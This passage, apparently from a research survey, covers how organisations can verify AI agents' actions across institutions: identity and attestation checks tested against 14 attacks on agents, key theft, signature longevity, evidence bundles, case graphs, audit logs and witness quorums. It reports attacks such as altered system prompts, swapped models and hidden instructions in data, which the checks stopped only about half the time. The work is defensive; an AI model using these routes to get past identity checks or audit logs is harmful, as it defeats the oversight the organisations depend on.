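The three organisations also have no common format to adopt. Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard for checking chains of more than one step, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing as an idea shared by a few early sources, not yet a consensus. Even designs that share this principle can need different software. *InterSAGE* (2026) compares sets of permissions directly, while the rival AIP design puts rules in each token and requires the checker to run them through a logic engine.

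### Agent Trust Infrastructure

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Viet Nguyen and Mohammad Husain tested identity checks against attacks. In their design, two organisations exchange only the public keys of their certificate authorities. They have no shared authority above them, and each sets its own rules.

When a request arrives from another organisation, a program outside the language model checks the sender's key and certificate, then compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) with approved versions. It then checks each tool call against three rules, which forbid writing to another organisation's records, processing the same transaction twice, and reading records in bulk from a sensitive office. The program records allowed database reads and writes in the organisation's signed log.

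The experiment simulated eight universities with five agents each, built on six software frameworks, though the attacks involved only two of the universities. Nguyen and Husain tried 14 attacks on agents running five different models, with five wordings and three repeats, or 75 trials per attack. They added the checks in stages, and a panel of five language models voted on whether each attack had been stopped. These are the ten attacks that a check clearly reduced:

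| Attack | Stopped before adding the check | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a key | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from an unknown authority | 56% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37% | 93% |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Authority certifies another organisation's agent | 75% | 100% |
| Swapped model | 0% | 100% |
| Tampered tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |
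| Repeated transaction | 15% | 75% |
| Request to change another organisation's records | 16% | 71% |

Overall, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the checks (92%) as without them (91%), and checking a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

The results for individual attacks are more informative than the average, which depends on which attacks were chosen. Checking a certificate's date stops expired certificates regardless of the model, while without that check the attack fails only if the model happens to refuse. The checks did little against hidden instructions in data, which the system stopped 51% of the time at the start and 52% at the end. They also did little against requests that combined private data from two offices, because these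 look the same as legitimate work, though the log flags them for later review.

The overall figure includes some results that were inferred. For three attacks, Nguyen and Husain ran only the version without defences and the version with the relevant check, and worked out the other results from how the checks work. On the 11 attacks they ran in full, the figure rose from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test, and some early trials may have been scored on empty replies. Results for attacks that no check targeted still changed by 10 to 25 points between stages, so small differences mean little, but the gains of 44 points or more are well beyond that range.

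A bigger problem for federated verifiability is that all eight universities ran in one process and wrote to one shared log. One program had access to every call, so the experiment used no delegation grants, and the log doesn't record who delegated to whom. A real deployment would need delegation grants and a record of each delegation, and organisations would have to share those records with their other evidence.

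The experiment also did not test whether one organisation can check another's agent, because its check on the model, tools and prompt compared values inside the same process. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the caller's authority writes the approved set-up into the agent's identity token, every request carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiver compares the two. They did not measure this version. The report also comes from the caller's own computer, so a dishonest laboratory, or an attacker who controls its computer, can report the approved model while running another. Hardware-backed attestation might make this harder, but the prototype doesn't include it.

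Zhou also ties certificates to a hash of an agent's complete list of tools, so an agent that acquires a new tool loses its access until someone reauthorises it. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a supplier could change the code without changing the hash.

### Stolen and replaced keys

In Nguyen and Husain's "stolen certificate" test, the attacker had a certificate from an authority outside the federation. They did not test a stolen private key, which would let an attacker pass every identity check.

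Suppose a thief copies the laboratory agent's key on 1 March, and the laboratory notices the theft and revokes the key on 9 March. The thief's receipts from those eight days look exactly like the laboratory's own. *Agent Control Protocol* treats such a gap as irrecoverable, because revoking the key cannot undo what the thief has already done.

*Notarized Agents* judges a key by the time in the public log, so the thief gains nothing by backdating a receipt after 9 March. However, everything logged during the eight days stays valid. Moving the revocation date back to 1 March would invalidate the thief's receipts, but also the honest ones. A dishonest laboratory could then disown its receipt of 2 March by reporting that someone had stolen the key the day before.

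A better rule would make the laboratory answer for everything logged before it reports the theft. An honest laboratory would sometimes be held responsible for receipts signed by a thief, but nobody else can guard the key. The organisations would have to agree on this beforehand, because no signature check can distinguish the thief from the owner. The same goes for an agent that exceeds its authority. The second premise therefore depends partly on contract, because certificates connect a key to the laboratory, but an agreement is needed to make the laboratory responsible for what is signed with it.

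Organisations also routinely replace, or rotate, keys. Someone who steals a key might try to replace it with their own and take over the agent's identity. *NostrAgent* (2026) prevents this by having the agent publish a hash of its next public key in advance. Checkers reject any new key that doesn't match the hash, so the thief can sign with the stolen key but can't replace it.

After a key rotation, checkers still need the old public key to verify old receipts. The registry in *Notarized Agents* keeps it, and *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026) recommends publishing the period during which each key was valid and a record of every rotation. Checkers in *Notarized Agents* may use a copy of the registry that is up to 24 hours old, so they could still accept a revoked key for up to a day. ATI has no key rotation. Its identifiers are hashes of keys, so an agent with a new key would also have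 a new identifier, and something else would have to link it to the old one.

### Signatures that outlast their algorithm

Even a well-guarded key becomes unsafe if someone can work it out from public information. An RSA public key contains a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q, and an exponent e. The owner signs a message m, after hashing and formatting it, by computing

s = mᵈ mod n, where d·e leaves remainder 1 on division by (p−1)(q−1).

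Anyone who factors n into p and q can find d and sign whatever they like.

In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the AI model Claude to help factor an 896-bit number from a public list of RSA challenges. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two prime factors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and used the equivalent of about 30 years of processing time on a single graphics processor. The previous record had lasted just over two weeks, according to the title of *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

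Normal RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits, and according to Ivezic, ordinary computers can't factor them. But signed evidence has to stay reliable for as long as a dispute might depend on it, and a key that was safe when the evidence was signed may not be safe years later. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, also describes an attack that forged 1,024-bit RSA signatures without recovering the private key, though it works only on signatures without the usual formatting.

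The concern became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public faced no immediate threat and did not name the affected methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. ATI uses an elliptic-curve method, Ed25519, for its certificates and log.

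The Anthropic and OpenAI findings do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which include a signature method called ML-DSA. Anthropic had separately found a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-DSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), judged this attack far from practical. The group recommended continuing the move to the new standards, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that any one method is easy to replace.

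New receipts can use stronger signatures from the start, but once anyone can forge signatures made with the old method, the laboratory can plausibly call an old receipt a forgery. An independent timestamping service can prevent this by using a stronger method to sign a hash of the old receipt and its signature, together with the date. If it does so while the old method is still secure, the timestamp shows that the receipt existed before anyone could have forged it.

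The service doesn't have to do this for every receipt, because a new timestamp on one checkpoint covers all 1,200 records in the laboratory's log, as long as the hash function remains secure and the insurer keeps its receipt and inclusion proof. The insurer would also need to preserve the certificate and its revocation status from 2 March, and have them timestamped too. The insurer should arrange this itself, since the laboratory has little reason to preserve evidence that might be used against it.

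## Checking one workflow from several organisations' evidence

The third premise is that a verifier can combine evidence from several organisations to decide whether a claim is true. The hospital signs the order and the claim, and the laboratory signs the result. All of these signatures can be valid even if the result is for a different order, so the verifier also has to check how the records relate to each other.

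Alshammari and Bahsi have built two verifiers for this and tried both on healthcare workflows. The first, from August 2026, checks a bundle of evidence about a single message. The second, A2A-CaseVerify, followed in September and checks the whole chain of events behind a claim.

### Evidence bundles and policy profiles

In the first design, each message gets its own evidence bundle. The bundle for the hospital's claim can hold seven kinds of evidence, and each supports only a narrow conclusion:

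| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's signature | The hospital's agent wrote the claim | Whether anyone logged or received it |
| Log inclusion | The claim's hash is in the log | Whether the insurer received it |
| Witnessed checkpoint | A second key endorsed the checkpoint | Whether everyone saw the same log |
| Log continuity | The log only grew between two checkpoints | Whether other versions of it exist |
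| Checkpoint context | The checkpoint appears in a signed journal of checkpoints | Whether the log only grew |
| Delegation chain | The hospital's agent had authority to file the claim | Whether anyone completed the work |
| Acknowledgement | The insurer signed for the claim | Whether the insurer acted on it |

Inclusion in the log doesn't prove receipt. A log can contain the hash of a claim that never reached the insurer, or one that the insurer rejected. In one of Alshammari and Bahsi's tests, the receiving side refused ten messages because they lacked the earlier evidence they depended on, but their hashes were already in the log. An "OK" from the insurer's web server doesn't prove receipt either. To show that the insurer received the claim, the hospital needs an acknowledgement signed with the insurer's key.

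A policy profile is the list of checks that a bundle must pass. Every profile includes checks on the bundle's format, the message's hash, the sender's signature, the inclusion proof and the signed checkpoint. Alshammari and Bahsi define one profile that adds four more checks (witness, continuity, delegation and checkpoint context) and four others that each leave out one of those four. A separate setting determines whether the bundle must contain an acknowledgement.

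Passing a profile and supporting a claim are different things. For a bundle B, a profile P and a claim c,

B is accepted under P if B passes every check in P;

B supports c under P if Req(c) ⊆ P and B passes every check in Req(c),

where Req(c) is the set of checks that c needs. The claim "the insurer received this message" needs the five basic checks and the acknowledgement check. If the profile leaves out the acknowledgement check, the verifier can accept the bundle, but the hospital can't use that result to argue that the insurer received the claim.

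The choice of profile matters because, with the same keys and inputs, a bundle that passes a long list of checks also passes any shorter one. A hospital with weak evidence would therefore prefer a short list, so the organisations have to agree on a profile before any dispute and record which version applied to each event. The prototype can save the original settings in the journal of checkpoints, but the verifier doesn't compare them with the settings the reviewer chooses later. The four additional checks are also off unless the reviewer turns them on.

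### A genuine result from the wrong test

To test the verifier, Alshammari and Bahsi generated 300 synthetic cases. In each one, a general practitioner refers a patient to a consultant, the consultant's agent orders an MRI scan, an imaging laboratory returns the result, and the insurer receives a claim. Each of these four messages has its own bundle, making 1,200 valid bundles in total.

They then made 17 faulty bundles, each with one change. They altered a message, swapped a hash in an inclusion proof, changed the scope of a delegation grant, removed the result behind a claim, or replaced that result with one from another case. With all four additional checks on, the verifier rejected all 17. It also reported the first check that failed, so the insurer would know whether a result was missing or came from another case.

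These 17 faults did not include one that an insurer might well encounter. Suppose the laboratory measures a patient's potassium in the morning and again in the afternoon. The hospital's claim is for the afternoon test, but the bundle contains the morning result. That result is genuine and validly signed, with the right case number and test type. In a later study, Alshammari and Bahsi tried this kind of substitution on ten cases under all five profiles, and the verifier accepted the wrong result all 50 times.

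They fixed this by adding a signed reference. The claim now contains a commitment to the exact result it relies on, and the sender's signature covers that commitment. The new verifier rejected the wrong result all 50 times. It still accepted the right result when it was stored under a different file name, because the reference commits to the evidence, not its location. It also rejected claims in the old format, which lack this reference.

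The study found that matching case numbers are not enough to join records from two organisations. The later record has to identify the exact earlier record it depends on, and its signer has to sign that reference when making the record, because nobody can add it reliably once a dispute has begun.

It also shows that a perfect score on 17 faults means little, since the researchers chose the faults and had built the verifier to catch them. In 400 checks on malformed files, the verifier properly rejected only 120 and crashed on the other 280. A crash is better than a false acceptance, but it would leave the insurer without a verdict. After a repair, the verifier rejected all 400.

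### Why a longer history takes longer to check

With every check on, the verifier took a median of 930 milliseconds per claim. Without the checkpoint-context check it took 352 milliseconds, and no other single check made as much difference.

The cause is the journal of checkpoints. The verifier reads the whole journal twice for every claim, presumably once for the claim and once for the result behind it, and checks the signatures as it reads. This took about 42 milliseconds with 80 records in the journal and 583 milliseconds with 1,200, or roughly half a millisecond per record. At that rate, a journal of 100,000 checkpoints would add about 50 seconds to every claim.

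Most of this work is unnecessary. In a related test, Alshammari and Bahsi lengthened the journal from 80 to 1,200 records without changing the claim or its evidence. All the new records came after the checkpoint that the claim relied on, yet the total time for the claim rose from 299 to 853 milliseconds. They suggest adding an index so that the verifier can go straight to the checkpoint it needs, and keeping a list of the records it has already checked. Longer messages, delegation chains and workflows made almost no difference to the time for a claim within the ranges they tested.

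The exact timings deserve little weight. The August version of the study gave medians of 786 and 680 milliseconds in two experiments that ran the same checks on the same type of claim, and the surviving records were not enough to explain the difference. A second per claim also hardly matters in a dispute that arises months later.

### The case graph

An evidence bundle for a claim goes back only one step in this workflow. The verifier checks that the claim rests on a result, but not that the result answers an order or that a doctor started the case. A2A-CaseVerify checks the whole path from the start of the case to the claim.

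The problem of checking several organisations' records against an expected sequence of events predates AI agents. In *Federated Conformance Checking*, Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst (2025) describe a way to find miscommunications between organisations that keep their event logs private. They tested it on synthetic logs with planted faults, from a simulated supply chain of three organisations. They aimed to help partners improve a shared process, whereas the insurer may be dealing with a partner who lies.

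A2A-CaseVerify starts from messages in Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that agents use to delegate work to each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the protocol's four basic objects. An Agent Card describes an agent and how to reach it, a Task is a unit of work, a Message carries text or data, and an Artifact is what the task produced, such as a laboratory result. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the hospital's agent never sees the laboratory agent's tools, memory or plans. Records of A2A messages therefore show what passed between the organisations, but not what happened inside them.

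For the insurer's disputed claim, the program would build a case graph as follows:

1. Turn the records into events. Here there are four: the opening of the file, the order, the result and the claim. Each event has a case number and a place in the sequence.
2. Hash each event.
3. Link each event to the one it depends on. Hash the type of link together with the hashes of the two events.
4. Make all these hashes the leaves of a Merkle tree and compute its root.

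```
doctor opens file  <---  order  <---  result  <---  claim
```

Four events and three links give seven leaves, so the tree has the same shape as the seven-record example in the introduction to Merkle trees. The links are leaves too, so nobody can later attach the claim to a different result without changing the root.

To check the case, the verifier first recomputes all the hashes and compares the root with the one it expects. It then applies a profile, which in this design is a set of rules about the workflow. The healthcare profile requires a doctor's initiation, an order and a result, in the right sequence and from the same case. Every link must lead to an event in the bundle, and every event must lie on a path to the claim, so the hospital can't pad its case with unrelated documents. If everything passes, the verifier reports the claim as supported. Otherwise it rejects the claim and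 lists all the faults it found.

Both steps are necessary. If someone removes the laboratory's result after the root is computed, the root no longer matches. If the result was missing from the start, the hashes and root are all correct, and only checking the rules shows that a claim for a test has no corresponding result.

The researchers tested the program on one valid case and 13 altered versions of it. Seven versions contained a fault before the records were hashed, such as a missing order, an event from another case, or events in the wrong sequence. In the other six, the records were tampered with after hashing. The program accepted the valid case and rejected all 13 altered versions, and for each rejected version its list of faults included the intended one.

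It also accepted a valid bundle made with the official A2A software kit for Python. This shows that the format can hold the kit's own messages and tasks. But the test called the kit's code directly and sent nothing over a network, and the researchers built part of the request record themselves.

The insurer had three suspicions about its claim, and A2A-CaseVerify has a check for each. None of the checks is airtight:

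| The insurer's suspicion | What the verifier checks | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory never produced a result | The case contains a result | An invented result |
| The result belongs to another patient | Every event has the same case number | Another patient's value, filed under this case number |
| The hospital filed the claim before any result existed | The result comes before the claim in the sequence | Events recorded in a false sequence |

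### Who supplies the root and the rules

The insurer can't rely on a matching root without knowing where the expected root came from. A2A-CaseVerify does not establish who sent a message or whether an agent is genuine. The hospital could therefore invent a laboratory result, link it to the order and the claim, hash everything and compute a root. If it then gave the insurer both the bundle and the root, the two would match.

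The expected root has to come from a source the hospital can't control. For example, all three organisations could sign it when the hospital files the claim, but each would have to check its own events first. Someone also has to collect all the event hashes to compute the root. That was easy in the tests, where a single prototype recorded the exchanges, but it is harder when each organisation records only its own side.

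Another weak point is that the root does not cover the rules. Suppose the organisations agreed that a doctor must initiate every claim, and a reviewer later applies a profile without that rule. A case with no doctor would then pass, and its root would be unchanged. Adding a hash of the agreed rules to the tree would fix this. The evidence-bundle verifier has much the same problem, because it doesn't compare the reviewer's settings with the original ones.

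The two designs would work better together. Signed bundles would show which organisation vouched for each event, and the graph would show how the events fit together. However, the witness in the bundle prototype is not independent of the log. The two have separate keys, but Alshammari and Bahsi ran both under one administrator, and the witness signs without checking that entries have only been added to the log, not changed or removed. The witness's signature would add little in a real dispute until an outside party ran the witness.

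The organisations' verifiers also need to agree, because the evidence settles nothing if the hospital's program accepts a bundle and the insurer's rejects it. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) tested this with two verifiers that shared no code. On the first full run, they disagreed about 5 of 879 messages. All five contained numbers too large for the usual format, such as 1 followed by 400 zeros, which one program read as infinity and the other treated as an error. Ghosh made the rule for numbers stricter, and the two then agreed on all 926 messages in the final test. Neither of Alshammari and Bahsi's designs has had a comparable test.

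### Evidence that was true once

Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) is also a useful comparison because its test cases were more realistic. In PCM, when one agent tells another that something happened, the message carries records from a log that the sending agent cannot write to. Ghosh used real software tests, web requests, file changes and human approvals to produce 926 messages, of which 712 were lies of 16 kinds. Some lies cited events that never happened, and others reused records from a different run or claimed broader authority than had been granted.

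A receiver that checked only the sender's signature accepted 643 of the 712 lies, while PCM accepted 10. PCM also recognised 76 of 78 honest claims, and the two it missed were about nonexistent web pages that the agent had requested.

Ghosh built both the protocol and the test, which is a reason for caution. However, Ghosh wrote down four predictions and their pass marks before the first run, and plainly reports that PCM failed two of them, including the prediction that it would accept no lies. The results also depend on an honest signing service outside the agent's control. If a dishonest laboratory runs that service itself, PCM has the same weakness as a gateway.

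The ten lies that went undetected all relied on stale evidence. In five, the software had passed its tests but failed them after someone changed the code, and the sender cited the earlier pass. That record was genuine but no longer described the software accurately. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that the agent had since overwritten.

The same thing could happen in the hospital's case. The laboratory reports a potassium value on 2 March and withdraws it on 3 March, after finding that the sample had spoiled. On 4 March, the hospital files its claim and cites the original result. Alshammari and Bahsi's signed reference shows which result the hospital relied on, but not whether that result was still valid. The claim still counts as supported, and the insurer pays for a test whose result the laboratory had already withdrawn.

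An age limit on evidence would catch some of these cases, and one of Ghosh's verifiers prints the age of the oldest record for certain claims so the receiver can apply one. But many medical results stay valid for months, so an age limit could reject results that are still valid. It would be better to require the laboratory to log every withdrawal and the insurer to ask for a result's current status before paying.

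### A supported claim can still be wrong

Even with honest records, complete links and current results, the verifier checks only whether the evidence satisfies the rules. If the hospital ordered an unnecessary potassium test, the evidence still contains every event and supports the claim. Someone with medical knowledge has to look at the patient's chart to judge whether the test was necessary.

The claim can also be commercially wrong. The hospital might charge $40 for a test that its contract with the insurer prices at $25, or the patient's cover might have ended in February. The organisations could add rules to catch some of these errors, and a price limit is easy to check. But the program checks one case at a time, so it might still accept two cases that bill for the same test.

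A rejected claim also doesn't tell the insurer who is at fault. If the result is missing, the laboratory may not have produced it, or the hospital may have left it out. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) grades each party's responsibility for a bad outcome by re-running events without the suspect messages, but this gives exact answers only if every component behaves identically when run again.

The third premise therefore holds in a limited form. A verifier can join evidence from several organisations if each record carries a signed reference to the one it depends on and the organisations have fixed the rules and a trusted root beforehand. The verifier can then decide whether the evidence supports the hospital's claim under those rules. This does not settle whether the insurer should pay, which for some claims will depend on the chart, the contract or the honesty of whoever made the first record.

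A hospital with a valid claim can also fail the check because it has lost a bundle. Alshammari and Bahsi do not treat a missing bundle as proof that the event never happened, although their verifier can only accept or reject the bundles it receives. Ghosh marks claims with missing evidence as "unproven" rather than "failed". When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, PCM marked the claims in all 60 as unproven and rejected none of the messages.

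## Missing and conflicting records

The fourth premise is that the evidence is complete and that everyone has seen the same version of each log. Four things can go wrong. A log can lack an event. Its owner can show different versions of it to different parties. Two organisations' logs can disagree about the same event. Two records can also match word for word while their signers mean different things. Cryptography is very good at exposing different versions of a log, helps somewhat with missing events and disagreements, and does almost nothing about differences in meaning.

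### An intact log can lack an event

The laboratory's 1,200 records can all have valid signatures and proofs even if its agent took 1,201 actions, because hash chains and Merkle trees protect only the records entered into them. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a logging system for AI agents and explicitly list completeness as a "non-goal". An action can bypass their recorder just as it can bypass Gupta's wrapper. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an agent's own evidence to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, whereas a real flight recorder is sealed by the manufacturer and opened by an independent investigator. By that standard, Agent Flight Recorder is a logbook, since the agent's operator runs it.

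The laboratory might also record an event but leave it out of the evidence it hands over. Sequence numbers help the hospital notice this. If it receives records 14, 15 and 17, it can ask for 16. The numbers have to run separately for each partner, though. If the laboratory numbers its whole log in one series, the hospital might hold records 730 and 745, and the 14 in between could all concern other customers. An event the laboratory never recorded has no number, so it leaves no gap.

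Organisations can also sign a list of records before any dispute arises. In *VERA* (2026), a design for withdrawing authority that agents have delegated across organisations, verifiers compare the delegation records they receive with signed lists of the records that should be there, so leaving one out causes a mismatch. The hospital and the laboratory could similarly sign a count each evening of the orders that had passed between them. But an organisation can lie when it makes the list, and *VERA* does not solve the problem of a dishonest deployer.

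### Matching the two sides' records

The other side's log offers better protection. An order leaves the hospital and arrives at the laboratory, so both should have a record of it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, worked out how to make such records binding in networks of computers run by different organisations. Each log entry k has a sequence number s(k), a type t(k), some content c(k), and a hash

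h(k) = H(h(k−1) ‖ s(k) ‖ t(k) ‖ H(c(k))).

The log's owner signs the sequence number and the hash together. Because the hashes form a chain, this signature commits the owner to the entry and to everything before it. An order from the hospital would go through these steps:

1. The hospital writes a "sent" entry in its log. It sends the order together with the entry's number, the previous hash and its signature on the new hash.
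2. The laboratory recomputes the hash from the order it received and checks the signature. If the check fails, it discards the order.
3. The laboratory writes a "received" entry that includes the hospital's signature, and returns an acknowledgement with its own number, previous hash and signature.
4. The hospital recomputes the laboratory's hash and checks that signature.

Each side now holds the other's signed commitment to having logged the order. If the laboratory deletes its "received" entry, it can't produce a log that matches the hash it signed. It can't invent an order either, because a "received" entry counts only if it includes the hospital's signature. Receipts that only the receiver signs don't provide both protections.

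The three organisations couldn't adopt all of PeerReview, though. To check whether a computer behaved correctly, PeerReview's auditors fetch its log, feed the recorded inputs into another copy of its software, and compare the outputs. This requires access to the raw log, which federated verifiability is supposed to avoid. It also requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models don't do this as companies normally run them. Matching messages is easier because the formula above uses only a hash of each entry's content, so an outsider can follow the chain without reading the content.

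### What two silent parties can hide

Matching fails if both sides leave out the same record. The method of Haeberlen and colleagues can detect a fault only if it affects a message that some honest party sees, and they describe an accomplice that sees another computer break the rules and keeps quiet. In the spoiled potassium sample case, the hospital and the laboratory could agree not to log the withdrawal on 3 March so that the hospital can still file its claim. Their records would match, and the insurer, which never received the withdrawal, would have nothing to compare them with.

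An action that involves no other organisation, such as copying patient data to another folder, is even easier to hide. Haeberlen and colleagues consider a fault that no honest party can observe to be of little practical relevance, because the faulty computers look correct from the outside. That is reasonable for the file-sharing and email systems on which they tested PeerReview, but much less convincing for a hospital, where a hidden fault can harm a patient who isn't part of the network.

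As with a false receipt, the remedy has to come from other sources, such as a courier's or a bank's own records. Another approach, which Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest as future work, is to run the recording gateway inside protected hardware that can prove to outsiders that it is running an unmodified, published program. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but someone could still steal the hardware's key or act through a channel that the gateway doesn't cover.

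### Who signs first

Exchanging a result for a signed acknowledgement is risky for whichever party goes first. If the laboratory sends its result first, the hospital can read it and never acknowledge it. If the hospital signs first, the laboratory can keep the signature and never send the result.

An exchange is fair if either both sides get what they wanted or neither does. Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties who don't trust each other can't guarantee a fair exchange on their own. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, summarise the proof, which works by contradiction:

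1. Suppose that a protocol is always fair. It has to end, so there is some round, n, in which the laboratory first obtains a usable acknowledgement. After round n−1 it doesn't yet have one.
2. The hospital doesn't trust the laboratory, so it takes part in round n only if it already has the result. It must have obtained the result in some earlier round.
3. If the hospital had stopped at that point, it would have had the result while the laboratory had no acknowledgement. The protocol is therefore not always fair.

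The proof assumes that a single message can take the laboratory from knowing nothing about the signature to having all of it. Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985), in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, avoid this by having both sides release their secrets a little at a time. At each stage, both need about the same amount of computation to work out the rest. A party that stops at a late stage might be one bit ahead, so the other would need about twice as long to finish. This is approximately fair only if both sides have similar computing power, and a large insurer may have far more than a small laboratory. The protocol also takes many messages to exchange a single receipt.

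A trusted third party is more practical, and it doesn't have to be involved in every exchange. In what researchers call an optimistic protocol, the two sides contact the third party only if something goes wrong. One of the methods that Pagnia and colleagues describe could work like this for the potassium result:

1. The laboratory sends the hospital a hash of the result.
2. The hospital signs an acknowledgement for a result with that hash, and encrypts the signature so that only the third party can decrypt it. It sends this to the laboratory, along with a cryptographic proof that the encrypted data contains a valid signature.
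3. The laboratory checks the proof and sends the result.
4. The hospital sends the acknowledgement unencrypted.

If the hospital skips the last step, the laboratory takes the result and the encrypted acknowledgement to the third party. The third party checks the result against the hash, forwards it to the hospital, and decrypts the acknowledgement for the laboratory. The drawback is that the third party sees a patient's result in a dispute.

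Even a third party can't settle every complaint. Pagnia and colleagues point out that only the receiver knows when an item arrived. A potassium result might be useless a day later, so the hospital could acknowledge receiving it and still claim, truthfully or not, that it came too late.

### Proof and suspicion

PeerReview has different verdicts for proven misconduct and for silence, rather than trying to guarantee a fair exchange. A computer is "exposed" if someone holds proof against it, such as two signed hashes that can't belong to the same log. It is "suspected" if it hasn't answered a message or a request for part of its log.

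The distinction is necessary because a refusal to answer can look exactly like a slow network. If the hospital doesn't acknowledge a result, the laboratory passes the message to the hospital's witnesses, who forward it to the hospital. PeerReview's witnesses also fetch and check logs, as well as countersigning checkpoints. The hospital can clear itself at any time by acknowledging the message, but until it does, the others can refuse to deal with it. Haeberlen and colleagues show that an honest party is never exposed and never stays suspected forever, as long as messages eventually get through.

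The insurer should treat a missing acknowledgement as a good reason to ask questions or hold back a payment, but not as proof of fraud. Ghosh treats missing evidence in much the same way.

Suspicion of a silent party can also expire in PeerReview, because users eventually delete old log entries. A party that stays silent until then may become trusted again, but proof of misconduct stays valid without the log. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping entries for at least several months. The insurer's dispute begins months after the test, so the three organisations should keep their entries for as long as anyone can contest a claim.

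This checking takes little work for three organisations, but the work grows quickly as a federation gets larger. Suppose there are 1,000 organisations and up to 100 are dishonest. Each organisation needs 100 witnesses to guarantee that every observable fault is detected. Nine witnesses each are enough, according to the formula in *PeerReview*, if the federation accepts a one-in-a-million chance that some organisation has only dishonest witnesses.

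### One log, two versions

Missing records are different from a split view, in which each version of the log may look complete. Suppose the laboratory discovers on 3 March that the potassium sample had spoiled. Its contract with the insurer requires it to log a withdrawal, and an auditor working for the insurer checks that it does. But the hospital won't pay for the test if it learns of the withdrawal.

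The laboratory therefore builds two versions of its log, each with 1,200 records. The versions are identical before record 760, which is the withdrawal in the auditor's version and a routine temperature reading in the hospital's. The laboratory signs one checkpoint for the hospital and another for the auditor.

Every inclusion proof that the hospital or the auditor requests leads to the root in its own checkpoint. Consistency proofs from checkpoints signed before 3 March also work for both, so neither can find anything wrong on its own.

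If the hospital and the auditor compare checkpoints, however, they will see that the laboratory signed two different roots for a log of 1,200 records. They don't need to see any of the records, and they can show the two signatures to anyone as proof. They also need a consistency proof from the laboratory if the checkpoints cover different numbers of records, say 1,150 and 1,200. The laboratory can't produce one, but it may simply not reply, and then they can suspect that it signed conflicting logs but can't prove it.

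Comparing checkpoints takes almost no effort, but the right parties have to do it, and the hospital may not know that the auditor exists. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for IT security, notes that this kind of comparison, known as gossip, needs broad participation. Organisations may not want to take part, because they may be competitors and reluctant to share information, as Haeberlen and colleagues observe in *Practical accountability for distributed systems*.

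### How many witnesses are enough

With witnesses, the comparison becomes routine. The hospital and the auditor accept only checkpoints that witnesses have countersigned. Under *tlog cosignature*, a witness's signature means that the checkpoint was for the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen as of a stated time. It doesn't mean that the records are true. For example, transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains that a witness to a log of device software can't tell whether the software is legitimate.

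A single signature also does not rule out another version of the log. The laboratory could send the hospital's version to one witness and the auditor's version to another, and both witnesses could sign honestly. A record at AIREP's Witnessed level, which requires only one independent signature, has the same weakness if the two readers rely on different witnesses.

The solution is to require so many signatures that any two groups of signers must share an honest witness. Let n be the number of witnesses, f the number who are dishonest, and q the number of signatures that a checkpoint needs. Suppose that two conflicting checkpoints both get q signatures. That makes 2q signatures from only n witnesses, so at least 2q − n witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness never does this, because it asks for a consistency proof between the two and none exists. Two conflicting checkpoints are therefore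 impossible if

2q − n > f.

With seven witnesses, two of them dishonest, and five signatures required, 2q − n is 3, which is more than 2. The laboratory's best strategy is to divide the five honest witnesses between its two versions:

| Witnesses | Hospital's checkpoint | Auditor's checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 dishonest | 2 signatures | 2 signatures |
| 3 honest, shown the hospital's version | 3 signatures | None |
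| 2 honest, shown the auditor's version | None | 2 signatures |
| Total | 5, accepted | 4, rejected |

If four signatures were enough, both checkpoints would pass. If six were required, the two dishonest witnesses could block every checkpoint by refusing to sign. The required number of signatures can therefore be at most n − f. Combined with the first condition, this gives n > 3f, so tolerating two dishonest witnesses takes at least seven witnesses in total.

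Niels Möller derived an equivalent rule on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source system for public logs. He also noted that the system needs at least four witnesses to tolerate even one failure. The hospital, the laboratory and the insurer would therefore need at least one outside witness if they wanted to act as witnesses for each other.

A simple majority of witnesses is not enough to prevent a split view. In January 2025, members of the Sigsum list discussed a policy that required eight signatures from 15 witnesses. Two groups of eight might share only one witness (2q − n = 1), and Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log and that witness could create a split view. A different seven honest witnesses would sign each version, and the dishonest one would sign both.

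He still thought the policy was a reasonable start. The witnesses were devices of the same kind, and he reasoned that the easiest attack might be through their software updates, which could compromise all 15 as easily as one. The formula counts dishonest witnesses but doesn't measure how likely they are to fail together. If the laboratory's parent company ran three of the seven witnesses, the insurer should assume all three could be dishonest at once.

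Möller's rule also assumes that everyone uses the same policy. If the hospital and the auditor accept different sets of witnesses, the laboratory can show each set a different version, even if every witness is honest.

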